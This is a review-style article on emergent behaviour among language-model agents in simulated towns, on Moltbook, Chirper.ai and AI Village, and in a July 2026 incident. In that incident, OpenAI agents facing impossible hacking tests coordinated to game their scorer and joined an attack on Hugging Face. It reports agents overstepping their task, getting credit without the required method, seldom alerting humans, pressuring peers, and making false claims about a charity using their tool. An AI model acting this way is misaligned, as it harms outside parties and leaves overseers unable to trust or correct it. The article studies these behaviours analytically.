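The paper's figures are much less dramatic. The two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent, Kade. A Gemini agent called Flora had been setting fire to buildings for days and had burned down Kade's home and the library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice.

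Kade stole only from the agent that burned its home, which looks more like retaliation than like having learned from its neighbours that theft was normal. Its instructions to take the risks that other agents avoid may also have contributed. The comparison with the Claude town is weak because Kade took only 1,826 actions there, against 4,122 in the mixed town. Even at the mixed town's rate of violations, it would have had about a one in four chance of committing none in the Claude town.

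The episode still shows a limit of testing agents only among copies of themselves. Nobody in the Claude town burned down Kade's home, so observers there could not see how Kade would react if someone did.

The Grok agents changed far more. Violations made up about 4.6% of their actions in the Grok town but only 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues think the Grok agents' more law-abiding neighbours restrained them. But violence in the Grok town began when one resident punched another, which immediately punched back. Grok agents may therefore have got into fewer feuds in the mixed town because they had fewer Grok neighbours, without adopting anybody's norms.

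The roles also differed between the towns. In the Grok town, Grok agents filled every role, including the conflict mediator and the resource strategist, whose instructions mention destabilising rivals. In the mixed town, Gemini agents held those two roles, and the three Grok agents were a scientist, a tool designer and an intelligence specialist. The mixed town's conflict mediator committed only three violations, so roles alone don't determine behaviour. To separate the effect of an agent's role from the effect of the other agents around it, researchers would need to run the mixed town many times and shuffle which model played which resident.

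### Projects that the prompts had asked for

Some residents took on projects that look like agendas of their own. In the mixed town, the other Claude agent, Lovely, published a statistical analysis of its neighbours' aggression, made predictions to check later and cited a paper by Kade. Akkil and colleagues call this research a self-organised programme. Lovely also built a monument to residents who had died.

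Lovely chose the details, but the direction came from its instructions. The prompt describes science as the "richest calling" in the town, and Lovely's role was to preserve shared history and create traditions. It would be more surprising if the intelligence specialist had built the monument. These are collective projects at most. Unassigned goals would be hard to find in this world because the prompt gives every resident the ultimate goal to "live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment", and nearly anything an agent did would fit that goal.

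Mira, a Gemini agent, went against even that broad instruction. According to the company's summary, it cast the deciding vote for its own removal after relations in the town broke down. In its diary, Mira called this the only act left that "preserves coherence". An agent with a fixed drive to survive would not have voted that way. But the diary entry reads like the end of a tragic novel, which is a reason to doubt that it reveals the agent's motives.

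### Writing that outlives its author

Agents in Civ50 returned moments after they died, so the colony never had to replace Ada. *TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a world where agents die permanently. They live on a grid, where they gather and exchange limited energy, talk and have offspring. They can also write texts that stay on the grid after they die, where later agents can read and change them. The grid starts with only the agents and basic resources, and has no town hall or list of crimes.

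The language model does not change during a run, so one generation's work reaches later ones mainly through these texts. One GPT-5.1 agent wrote, "The grid forgets; artifacts remember." For a culture to accumulate, the agents need to pass ideas on accurately, keep the useful changes and go on improving them.

The researchers found cooperative norms, division of labour, attempts at government, and families of texts derived from one another. They traced differences between runs to particular inventions and ways of organising. If a single text can change how a society develops, one run of a simulation like Civ50 is a poor predictor of the next.

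Scarcity made the agents in the Gathering game more aggressive, but they could not talk or share. The agents in TerraLingua, by contrast, could give each other energy. They were also language models, which developers train to be helpful before any experiment begins.

The researchers relied heavily on an AI observer to identify these norms and institutions. It read the logs without influencing the agents. This makes it possible to study far more behaviour than people could read, but AI observers can misclassify what they read. In Emergence World's mixed and Gemini towns, a language model searching for deception flagged 44 actions. The researchers confirmed 17, found that 10 were not deception, and could not check the other 17. An observer trained on a lot of anthropology might similarly identify institutions that aren't there.

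A simulated world with permanent death could also show what a leader's position depends on. Suppose the first agent in a directory becomes the leader and then dies. If the others turn to the next name on the list, the position depended on the list. If they keep following the dead leader's written plan and defer to whoever maintains it, the authority now comes from the plan. The same applies to a company that replaces copy 4 after it has become the others' unofficial boss. If the others are following a plan that copy 4 wrote, deleting copy 4 would change very little.

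### Earlier towns and familiar stories

These simulations build on *Generative Agents*, a 2023 Stanford University study that placed language-model agents in a small simulated town called Smallville. According to Akkil and colleagues, the study had its agents record their experiences, judge which memories were important and regularly reflect on them. The agents showed believable social behaviour over a few simulated days. *Project Sid* (2024) placed agents in Minecraft and reported that they developed specialised roles, followed and changed collective rules, and passed on culture and religion. BBC Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village* puts the number of agents at a thousand. Altera, the company behind the project, warned in *What is Project Sid?* that one agent's failure to communicate could spread through the social hierarchy and pull the group ever further from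 its original goal.

*Artificial Leviathan*, also from 2024, was based on the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's argument that people without a government would live in constant conflict until they submitted to a sovereign. The agents followed a similar course, fighting at first and later accepting a sovereign.

Such a close match is hard to interpret because Hobbes's argument and many summaries of it are in the training data. The same problem affects the other simulations, including the colony's blameless review and Mira's farewell. An open-ended world gives agents more freedom than a pricing game does, but it also resembles more stories, and a model with no clear next action can continue one of them.

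Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by building worlds where following the familiar story would be a mistake. In a version of *Artificial Leviathan*, for example, they could make the sovereign unable to protect anyone. Agents responding to their situation should then stop obeying the sovereign, whereas agents following Hobbes would probably keep handing over their power.

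## Observations of agents on public platforms

Thousands of people bring their own agents to a public platform, and nobody sees all the agents' instructions, unlike in a simulated town, where the researchers write every prompt. The largest example is Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit that opened on 28 January 2026. AI agents post, comment and vote there in topic-based communities, and humans are supposed only to read.

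### How agents came to post on Moltbook

Most of the agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joins. The owner installs a file of instructions for using the site, then verifies the agent by email and with a post on X. The agent follows the file and adds Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a list of tasks it repeats on a schedule. At each heartbeat it downloads a second file from Moltbook's server and works through the steps, such as checking the feed and perhaps writing a comment. The owner can also give the agent a personality or tell it what to post.

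The ban on human posts was easy to get around. Li cites investigations which found that Moltbook had left its database open, so anyone could post as any agent, and that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026, and the site is still running. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) covers 78 days, including some after the sale, but most of the datasets listed in *The Moltbook Files* cover only the first few weeks.

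### A religion and some manifestos

Within days, agents on Moltbook appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, declared humanity obsolete and invented a secret language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Li looked for the first post on each of six such themes. In three cases, including the religion, the first author posted at irregular times, which Li treats as a sign of human prompting. None of the six clearly began with an agent that kept a regular schedule. Moltbook had suggested one theme, agents writing about "my human", by proposing posts such as "share something you helped your human with today".

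Li also argues that people kept these themes going, because the themes became rarer after Moltbook shut down to fix the database and agents had to log in again. Posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06%. But "my human" posts also became almost four times rarer, and Li attributes those posts to the site's instructions. A drop therefore doesn't show who was behind a theme, since the novelty may have worn off.

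Li's estimate that 54.8% of classifiable accounts showed signs of human influence has a similar weakness. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, and counted a result above 1 as a sign of human influence. But Zerhoudi and colleagues report that Moltbook changed the heartbeat from every few hours to every 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for five days, then every half hour for another five, would score 1.24 without any human involvement. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active long-lasting agents, including one that typically acted every 0.012 seconds, which no person could do. Their analysis counted comments as well as posts, so its figures aren't directly comparable with Li's.

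Li checks the method mainly against the restart. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Li attributes to people reconnecting their agents by hand. Elsewhere, Li suggests that the share of regular posters was high over the next few days because they didn't need reconnecting and so came back first. These explanations contradict each other. The shutdown dates are also doubtful. Li describes a 44-hour shutdown from 31 January to 3 February, which would be 68 hours, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) counts 19,753 active agents on 2 February, within that period. People certainly steered some of the agents, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

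### Why popular agents may not have status

Attention on Moltbook is very unequal. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts over 40 days and found that 1% of agents received 43.5% of the upvotes, while more than half of the posts received none. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all interactions. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), a study of the first 12 days, describes "rapid hierarchy formation".

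An agent can get a lot of attention just by posting a lot. In Li and colleagues' data, eudaemon_0 received the most comments of any agent, with 4,462. *Autoreflection* (2026) counts 310 posts by eudaemon_0 over eleven days, along with 6,224 comments on other posts. The average author in Li and colleagues' data wrote about 7.5 posts and received about 47 comments. So eudaemon_0 received roughly 94 times as many comments as the average author, but it also wrote about 41 times as many posts. It received only a little over twice as many comments per post.

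The site's ranking can turn small early differences in upvotes into large ones. Suppose two equally good posts start with one upvote each, and the chance that a post gets the next upvote equals its share of the upvotes so far. In the long run, there is a 50% chance that one of the posts will have more than three quarters of the upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues suspect that something similar happens on Moltbook, where a post's upvotes correlate moderately with its number of comments (0.32) but hardly at all with its length. Early upvotes would make a post more visible, which would bring comments and further upvotes.

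Moltbook gives each agent a reputation score called karma. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) concludes that agents prefer to follow others with a good record. It also finds only a weak correlation (0.25) between how much an agent posts and how many followers it has, and infers that agents filter out noise. However, Zerhoudi and colleagues found no correlation between karma and followers (0.001). The agent with the most karma had 235,000 points but only four posts, and the researchers think such accounts received their karma from outside instead of earning it.

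If some agents had status, we would expect them to keep it from one day to the next. Li and colleagues ranked agents each day by the comments they received, giving more weight to comments from prominent agents, and found that the top-ranked agents kept changing. They also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received recommendations that referred to real accounts or posts. Those recommendations disagreed with one another.

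This is stronger evidence against a status hierarchy than unequal upvotes are for one. But it covers less than two weeks, during which the site grew from 19 active agents to as many as 23,000 in a day. Few agents stayed long enough to build a position. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 92.7% of agents that had acted at least five times had become inactive by the end of the 40 days.

### Do the agents influence one another?

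Agents on Moltbook rarely answer each other. When one agent commented on another's post, the second agent commented on one of the first agent's posts in about 1% of cases in Li's data and 3.3% in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data. For comparison, Zerhoudi and colleagues cite 22% for Twitter and 30% to 60% for other human communities, but the Twitter figure counts people who follow each other, which takes less effort than exchanging comments. Missing data may also make the Moltbook figures too low, and *Let There Be Claws* treats its own figure of about 1% as a lower bound. Still, 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts.

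People often repeat what wins approval and drop what doesn't. Li and colleagues tested whether agents also learned from feedback. They took ten posts by an agent, picked the three with the best scores and the three with the worst, and checked whether its next ten posts were more like the successful ones. On average they were not, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the scores. An agent's posts also did not become more similar to a post after the agent had commented on it.

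The test may have been unlikely to detect any learning. It included only agents with at least 20 posts within 12 days, and some of these heavy posters may have been running simple scripts. Most posts get no upvotes, so many agents would also have had little feedback to learn from.

Agents can also influence one another without lasting changes in what they write about. *Got a Secret?* (2026) examined how much agents reveal about their users and found that some revealed more after reading posts that treated such disclosures as normal. One agent, an extreme case, disclosed sensitive details in 27 of the 29 things it wrote. This fits the controlled experiments on conformity, in which agents followed a majority they could see but did not remember it afterwards.

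### The instructions behind the crowd

Changes to Moltbook's instruction files had more visible effects than anything the agents wrote to each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the files with activity before and after each change. When Moltbook limited what newcomers could do, the average number of actions on an agent's first day fell from 33 to 4. After a redesign of the heartbeat file around 1 March, posts fell by 48%. Agents ignored general advice, such as upvoting good posts, until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist.

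Some of these effects are less convincing than others, because every agent received the new files at about the same time and there was no comparison group. After a ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main community, the number of such posts fell by 83%. But their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so the total number of posts must have fallen by about 80%. Most of the drop in promotional posts therefore probably had a cause other than the ban.

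The files amount to a coordination hierarchy that the agents did not create, with the company at the top. If thousands of agents changed their behaviour on the same day because they had downloaded the same file, an outsider might wrongly think they had organised themselves.

Some apparent agendas come from the owners' instructions. The agent eudaemon_0 wrote mostly about how agents could trust one another, and its job, according to *Autoreflection*, was to build a security tool for communication between agents. Moltbook's main community filled up with automated posts that created cryptocurrency tokens. Li and colleagues describe this as spontaneous, but we don't know how many owners had told their agents to do it.

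### A year on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai is an older platform, similar to X, on which every user is a language-model agent. People write a short description of each agent, and the platform then runs the agent without further direction. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the agents use a pool of models. Each agent has a memory of its past actions and repeatedly chooses its next action from a list that includes posting, replying and following another agent.

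Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million posts and more than a million interactions among 32,000 of these agents, from April 2023 to May 2024. They found *homophily*, the tendency to form links with similar others. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow an agent whose posts resembled their own. The researchers measured similarity at the moment of following, so the link can't have caused it.

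Agents also reportedly influenced one another. Over a year, the similarity between connected agents' posts grew sixfold, and agents' posts moved away from the descriptions their owners had written. The similarity also grew among 4,805 agents that had no description, so shared instructions can't fully explain it.

Connected agents would also become more alike if all agents on the platform did, for example because the company changed the underlying models. Software for detecting AI-written text recognised the posts more easily over time, which is a hint of this. Comparing connected agents with pairs that were equally similar at first but never connected would help separate the two explanations. Hashemi and Macy call their study descriptive and say it doesn't establish causes.

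If the influence is real, agents may have influenced one another more on Chirper.ai than on Moltbook because they had a year to do so instead of 12 days. Memory may also matter, but researchers disagree about whether Moltbook's agents have lasting memory between sessions. Zerhoudi and colleagues say they don't, while Li and colleagues say they do.

About 31% of the Chirper.ai agents posted something toxic at least once. Toxic agents tended to follow each other, but less than toxic people do in the human networks used for comparison. Humans were a common subject of toxic posts, and hashtags on the site included "#KillAllHumans" and "#SaveHumanity". Agents that wrote about humans tended to be consistently for or against them.

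This is the closest thing on Chirper.ai to a hostile agenda, but much of it may come from the characters that people wrote for the agents. Hashemi and Macy trained a model to predict whether an agent was for or against humans. Using only the owner's description of the agent, the model scored 80 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy. Adding the posts and opinions of the agent's neighbours raised the score to 83. The agents could not act on their slogans, since they could do little more than post, follow and search the web.

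### Roles and disputes in AI Village

AI Village is much smaller, but its organisers publish the goals they set. AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks AI capabilities, started it in 2025 with four agents. It now has 27, built on models from several companies. According to Kozobarich (2026) in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, each agent has its own computer and a memory file, which it updates after every 40 actions. The agents share a group chat and documents, and the public can watch them work.

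Some roles arose from the work. When Grok 4 spent days failing to publish a personal website, Claude 3.7 built one for it, according to a machine-written summary by AI Digest. This help gives no sign that either agent ranked above the other. The village has also had an official leader, but only because the organisers told the agents to elect one to choose the week's goal. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!* reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 won a runoff after a three-way tie. The group then spent three days fixing a game.

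The fiercest disputes came from another game, in which each agent secretly rolled a die every day and became a saboteur if it rolled a one. Saboteurs had to hide a reference to an egg in the group's code. According to Kozobarich, DeepSeek decided that the untidy spacing in GPT-5's code was a hidden message about eggs, and the group voted GPT-5 out. The group also voted out an agent that had suffered a technical fault. When an organiser confirmed the fault was real, the agents let the vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that the expelled agent had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

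These alliances and accusations followed from the rules of the game, but the false record could have outlasted the game. An agent that reads in its notes that a colleague lied has a reason to distrust that colleague in the next project, so a false accusation could create a lasting reputation.

The agents have also trusted their own records over what people told them. In one case they spent a day looking for a document that did not exist. When humans told them so, the agents thought they were being deceived, and one later wrote that they had chosen "to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". This seems to have been an honest mistake rather than rebellion, since their logs showed that they had searched for the document. It is still a problem for oversight if a group's notes can outweigh a correction from the people in charge.

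For their work on global poverty, the agents built a tool to check who qualified for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International politely declined. The agents recorded the rejection as evidence that the tool was useful, and by the end of the campaign they were telling others that the charity was using it to check more than 100 million people. This was still a collective project, because the false claims served a goal the organisers had set.

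### What the agents chose to do

Every few weeks, the organisers let the agents choose their own goals. In an early free week, Claude Opus 4 played the number puzzle 2048 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a newsletter, according to AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to*. Gemini 2.5 Pro set out to document faults in the platform, though most were probably the agents' own mistakes. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) records that the choices in October 2025 included generative art, news digests and a program that fetched NASA's picture of the day. Later choices included a dashboard of the village's activity and a digital time capsule.

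None of the reported projects was an attempt to gain power or avoid oversight. They look like programmers' hobby projects, as one might expect from models trained on a great deal of programmers' writing. The evidence is limited because the agents were working in public and had been told to choose a goal. According to AI Digest, an organiser also urged them in February 2026 to keep acting and "not to sleep, wait, or monitor", so they were not free to do nothing.

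The free weeks also give little evidence about whether agents would keep a chosen goal during unrelated work. In December 2025, the organisers asked the agents to drop their previous goal and pick "something entirely new" (AI Digest, 2025).

### Learning more from public platforms

Public platforms let researchers watch far more agents than they could afford to run themselves, and for much longer. These platforms also bring together models and instructions that no single experimenter would have combined. In AI Village, agents from rival companies have to work with each other's mistakes, which doesn't happen in a group of identical copies.

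Researchers rarely know what owners told their agents, and they usually have no comparison group. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), which traces claims about AI identity on Moltbook to a small number of accounts, did not verify that those accounts were AI agents. It also did not compare Moltbook with a similar human forum, so it cannot show whether the pattern is specific to agents.

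A platform's owner could run controlled experiments. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a 2013 study of a site for humans in which researchers gave randomly chosen contributions a single upvote, which made further upvotes 32% more likely. Moltbook could do the same to measure how much its ranking affects attention. To test for the effect of status, it could show different agents the same post under either a well-known agent's name or an unknown one's, while hiding karma and keeping the post's position in the feed the same.

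## The July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents organised themselves

People built Moltbook and AI Village as places for agents to meet. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found their own way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within days the group had coordinators, recruiters and rules about who could change what, though nobody had put any of them in charge.

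Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed how this happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### What the investigators could see

OpenAI let the three investigators work at its offices for six days. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. To check for missing agents, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the authors. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and failed to find an author for only one. However, most transcripts lacked small stretches of activity. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) also notes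 that OpenAI did not preserve about 10% of the logs.

The investigation was narrow. OpenAI set the dates and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. About 95% of the agents used an internal research model, which the investigators could not run themselves, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could redact non-public details and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say they marked every redaction that mattered to their conclusions.

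Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, even though it had taken part in the incident. The investigators found that it made several errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. They warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The messages they quote are therefore stronger evidence than the model's summaries and counts.

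### A call for help

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests. Each agent had to extract a hidden piece of data from a program by using one specified weakness. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs, so many agents had no honest way to succeed.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 decided that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Another group of agents had started a message board about five hours earlier, but the new one soon became much more popular. A small early lead could have decided which board won, as with other conventions.

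The agent that started the board did not try to control it, and seems not to have realised that it was the founder. In its reasoning, it concluded that many agents must have discovered messaging at the same time.

About ten hours after the board opened, an agent with the same task as the founder arrived and asked for the founder's notes. The newcomer had a much larger computation budget left, so it could keep working for longer. The founder reasoned that the newcomer "can take over research" and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The two agents did not compete for the position, and nobody voted.

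This succession had a practical basis, unlike choosing whichever name comes first in a directory, because a long project needs a coordinator that will still be running the next day. Large budgets may also have made other agents leaders, but OpenAI redacted the amounts, so outsiders can't check whether agents with larger budgets generally had more influence.

### Who gave work to whom

The successor decided to delegate instead of doing everything itself, and complained of "too many duplicate efforts". It sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that these made up about 10% of all assignments on the board while the successor was active, falling from nearly 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July.

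The agents that took these assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the successor. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. Even at 15%, one agent's decisions would have reached well over a hundred others.

One project shows how the delegation worked. An agent thought of a risky way to learn how the tests were scored, and several others tried it on 9 July, but interest faded. The successor revived the project and appointed agents to run it. They looked for volunteers whose budgets had nearly run out, and when a promising one came forward, at least half a dozen other agents helped it prepare. The work had passed from a coordinator to a project leader to a volunteer, and no person had designed any of these roles.

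This was a loose coordination hierarchy. Even at the successor's peak, other agents sent about four fifths of the assignments. Excluding files and messages that the investigators could not classify, about 53% of the board's messages shared information or ideas, 27% were questions or requests, and only 5% were plans, claims of ownership or other coordination messages. The 5% figure is probably too low, because the software sorted messages by their opening words and would have missed an assignment inside a reply.

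Leadership also changed from one project to another. The successor sent some assignments during the attack on Hugging Face but was not one of its main coordinators. An agent called JAN183411 became a main coordinator soon after it made a breakthrough. It and another agent, LILY, assigned others to separate parts of the attack, which the agents called "lanes". Other agents had formed small teams with others that had exactly the same test.

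JAN183411's rise looks like a gain in status, but the others may have followed it only because it knew best what to do next.

The agents were probably willing to take orders from one another partly because of their training. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* cites the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who says the company now trains its models in some environments with other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to reach objectives together. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that the agents had some training in collaboration. This training makes the cooperation less surprising, but it doesn't explain which agents led or what roles developed, because nothing suggests that OpenAI specified either.

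### HOLD, VETO and the rights of an owner

The agents developed a small vocabulary for managing shared work. An "owner" was responsible for a resource or project. Agents used HOLD to tell others to leave something alone, and VETO to block an action another agent had proposed.

In one team, an agent called B owned a shared file that only it was supposed to replace. The file disappeared and B stopped responding. A teammate, D, had a spare copy but worried about breaking the rule. D recalled that another agent in a similar position had waited for a while before acting, so it waited too, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. B later returned, thanked D and took back control.

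D respected B's ownership while B was absent, even though D had the file and could have kept control. It treated an earlier case as a guide to when it could make an exception. B's position therefore didn't depend on being able to defeat D, unlike in the Chicken Coop, where each agent kept its rank by fighting back when challenged. D behaved much like a careful member of a software team, and may well have learned to do so from what such teams write.

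The rules often failed. One agent announced an important action and promised to stop if anybody vetoed it, but allowed only about 40 seconds for a reply. Another found that somebody had changed its work despite a HOLD, and suspected a reckless or malicious agent. The Claude copies with incompatible jobs had also been quick to suspect sabotage, although they really were blocking one another.

Some customs spread by imitation. As the board filled up, messages became hard to find, so on 9 July one agent created a personal inbox, which nobody used. About five hours later, another agent created one, apparently independently, and it slowly attracted messages. Other agents then set up their own inboxes, at least one of them explicitly copying the idea. Copies of one model that face the same problem can invent the same solution separately, so a custom that appears in several places has not necessarily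 spread from one agent to another.

On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted response. The agents had no reliable way to tell who had written a message, so some began adding digital signatures. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have followed a signed instruction without checking the signature, which suggests that agents sometimes followed instructions because they looked authoritative.

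### Agents that risked their own task

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the run of any agent that tried them. Volunteers often took part because they believed they had little to lose. Within hours of the first message, agents had found an improper way to produce the correct answers to the tests. But they believed that the scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had seen its answer this way, and they called such agents "poisoned".

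Recruiters used this belief to pressure volunteers. One agent, KAM1196A, had promised to try an experiment but then asked to wait two hours. Another agent told KAM1196A that it was poisoned and had no score to lose, that the results would "save" hundreds of others, and that it should honour its promise. KAM1196A hesitated to throw away its remaining budget, then decided it had to go ahead for the sake of continuity and fairness. The investigators aren't certain that it ran the experiment.

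An agent that thinks its own chances are poor doesn't have to care much about others to volunteer. Suppose it has a 2% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 100 other agents by one percentage point each. By volunteering, it gives up 0.02 of a pass on average, and the others gain one pass between them. Volunteering makes sense if the agent values another agent's pass at more than a fiftieth of its own.

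Some agents gave up more than this. One still had a very large budget when others urged it to end its run for an experiment. It worried about losing its own chance, but concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent volunteered for a test that might crash it beyond recovery, and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, the others concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

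Agents sometimes put their own tasks ahead of the group. The agent that had invented the risky method of studying the scorer set up its own version, then removed it minutes before submitting its answer because it thought the danger to its task outweighed the benefit.

Wijk and colleagues noticed almost no free-riding, in which an agent works only on its own task and leaves the general research to others. Agents preferred work that also helped their own task, and a small fraction did only such work, but most shared discoveries freely. Explicit trades, such as an offer to watch another agent's files in return for the same favour, were rare. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for agents helping their peers, but not for free-riding, so they may have missed some cases.

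The agents made all this effort because they feared a check that, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not set up. Any agent could apparently have passed by submitting the answer it already had. The mistake was hard to correct because an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could not tell the others what had happened. The group also looked for a general way to trick the scorer but never found one. The investigators think the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, but they can't say how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

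### The agents that said no

After an agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack grew from about 20% to more than 90% within hours. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Seeing others join gave agents some evidence that the attack might work, but it also seems to have given them an excuse to take part.

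One agent refused to take part after deciding that the activity was malicious. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* mentions other refusals, including one by an agent that called the work "clearly infrastructure hacking". Refusals were rare, but they show that the agents could decline and that the group had no way to force them to take part.

Agents in the group also restrained one another. One asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it. The agent that cast the veto was evidently willing to break into a company's systems, since it had made two of the discoveries that got the attack started.

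No agent tried to alert a human. The investigators' search found only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job or saw no easy way to do it. Others took their concerns to the message board, which they treated as a reasonable authority. Similarly, the AI Village agents had trusted their own records over the organisers' correction.

### When the coordinators stopped

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that GPT-5.6 Sol had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply, and on 13 July the company locked out the remaining agents.

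The loss of its leaders may not explain why the group collapsed. Many ordinary members stopped at the same time, and the attack had not produced the information about scoring that the agents wanted. Any of these could have reduced activity. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know which. If it had stopped only the eleven coordinators, or only eleven ordinary agents, the result would have been much better evidence of how far the group depended on its leaders.

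The organisation showed signs that it could recover. By 13 July, another agent had become an important coordinator and was among the first to use digital signatures. A later wave of agents found the board and adopted the signatures too, so the group's customs outlasted many of the agents that created them. The investigators did not examine this later period.

### Why the agents joined

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. One agent could have several reasons:

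| Reason that appeared in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

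The investigators had no time to check these tags carefully. An agent's stated reasons may also differ from what drives its behaviour, and agents that joined at the peak may differ from those that joined earlier. Small differences between the counts therefore mean little, but the gap between 97 and 21 is large.

The attack looks mainly like a collective project, since nearly all of these agents were trying to find out how to pass a test that people had given them. GPT-5.6 Sol judged that the main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, so most apparently joined without an order from a coordinator, and the hierarchy did more to organise the attack than to recruit agents for it.

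OpenAI had told the agents to use only the specified weakness, but they tried to get credit without doing so. Their goal had shifted from solving the test to appearing to have solved it. This was a serious failure to follow instructions, but the new goal still came from the test.

The 66 agents' interest in infrastructure and login details fits the theory of instrumental convergence, but it doesn't show that they valued those resources for their own sake. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out that the agents did not copy themselves elsewhere or try to obtain replacement computing power, which one might expect of agents trying to survive a shutdown. Some risked ending their own runs. Dean Ball writes the newsletter, and Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* identifies him as an OpenAI vice-president, so he has a stake in how people see the incident.

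Helping peers is the best candidate for an unassigned goal. One agent prepared an experiment whose results would arrive only after its own run had ended. It noted that the information would not help it but went ahead for the sake of the "shared pool", so wanting to pass its own test can't explain the decision. However, the agents it hoped to help were trying to pass tests that OpenAI had also assigned, and their training had encouraged cooperation. In the tests of loyalty between models, by contrast, protecting a peer from deletion did not help with any assigned task.

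The behaviour also didn't depend on one set of shared notes. According to One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents*, OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July without understanding what it was for, and agents were communicating again two days later. The tendency to look for other agents therefore came from either the models or their situation. The new agents also faced impossible tests, so their situation may be enough to explain it. If agents with solvable tasks looked for others to help, and kept helping after finishing their own work, it would be much more plausible that they had a goal nobody had assigned them.

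### A tribe, a hive or a test gone wrong

Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that the agents formed a tribe rather than a swarm. In a swarm, such as a flock of birds, each member reacts to its neighbours. Morris says a tribe also has shared norms, members who make sacrifices for the group, and lasting institutions. He sees all three in the agents' commands, risky experiments and digital signatures, and thinks they appeared in the same order as in human evolution.

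Unlike the word "swarm", the comparison reflects that an agent isn't just reacting to its neighbours when it follows precedent or adopts a custom from a member that has stopped running. But people had to develop norms and institutions from scratch, while these agents had learned from text written by people who already had them, so the order in which norms and institutions reappeared over five days is weak evidence of a shared path of development. Morris also compares the agents' attempts to alter their records with the way human communities manage their reputations. But the investigators found that these attempts were aimed at the automated scorer, and that agents very rarely reasoned about hiding anything from people.

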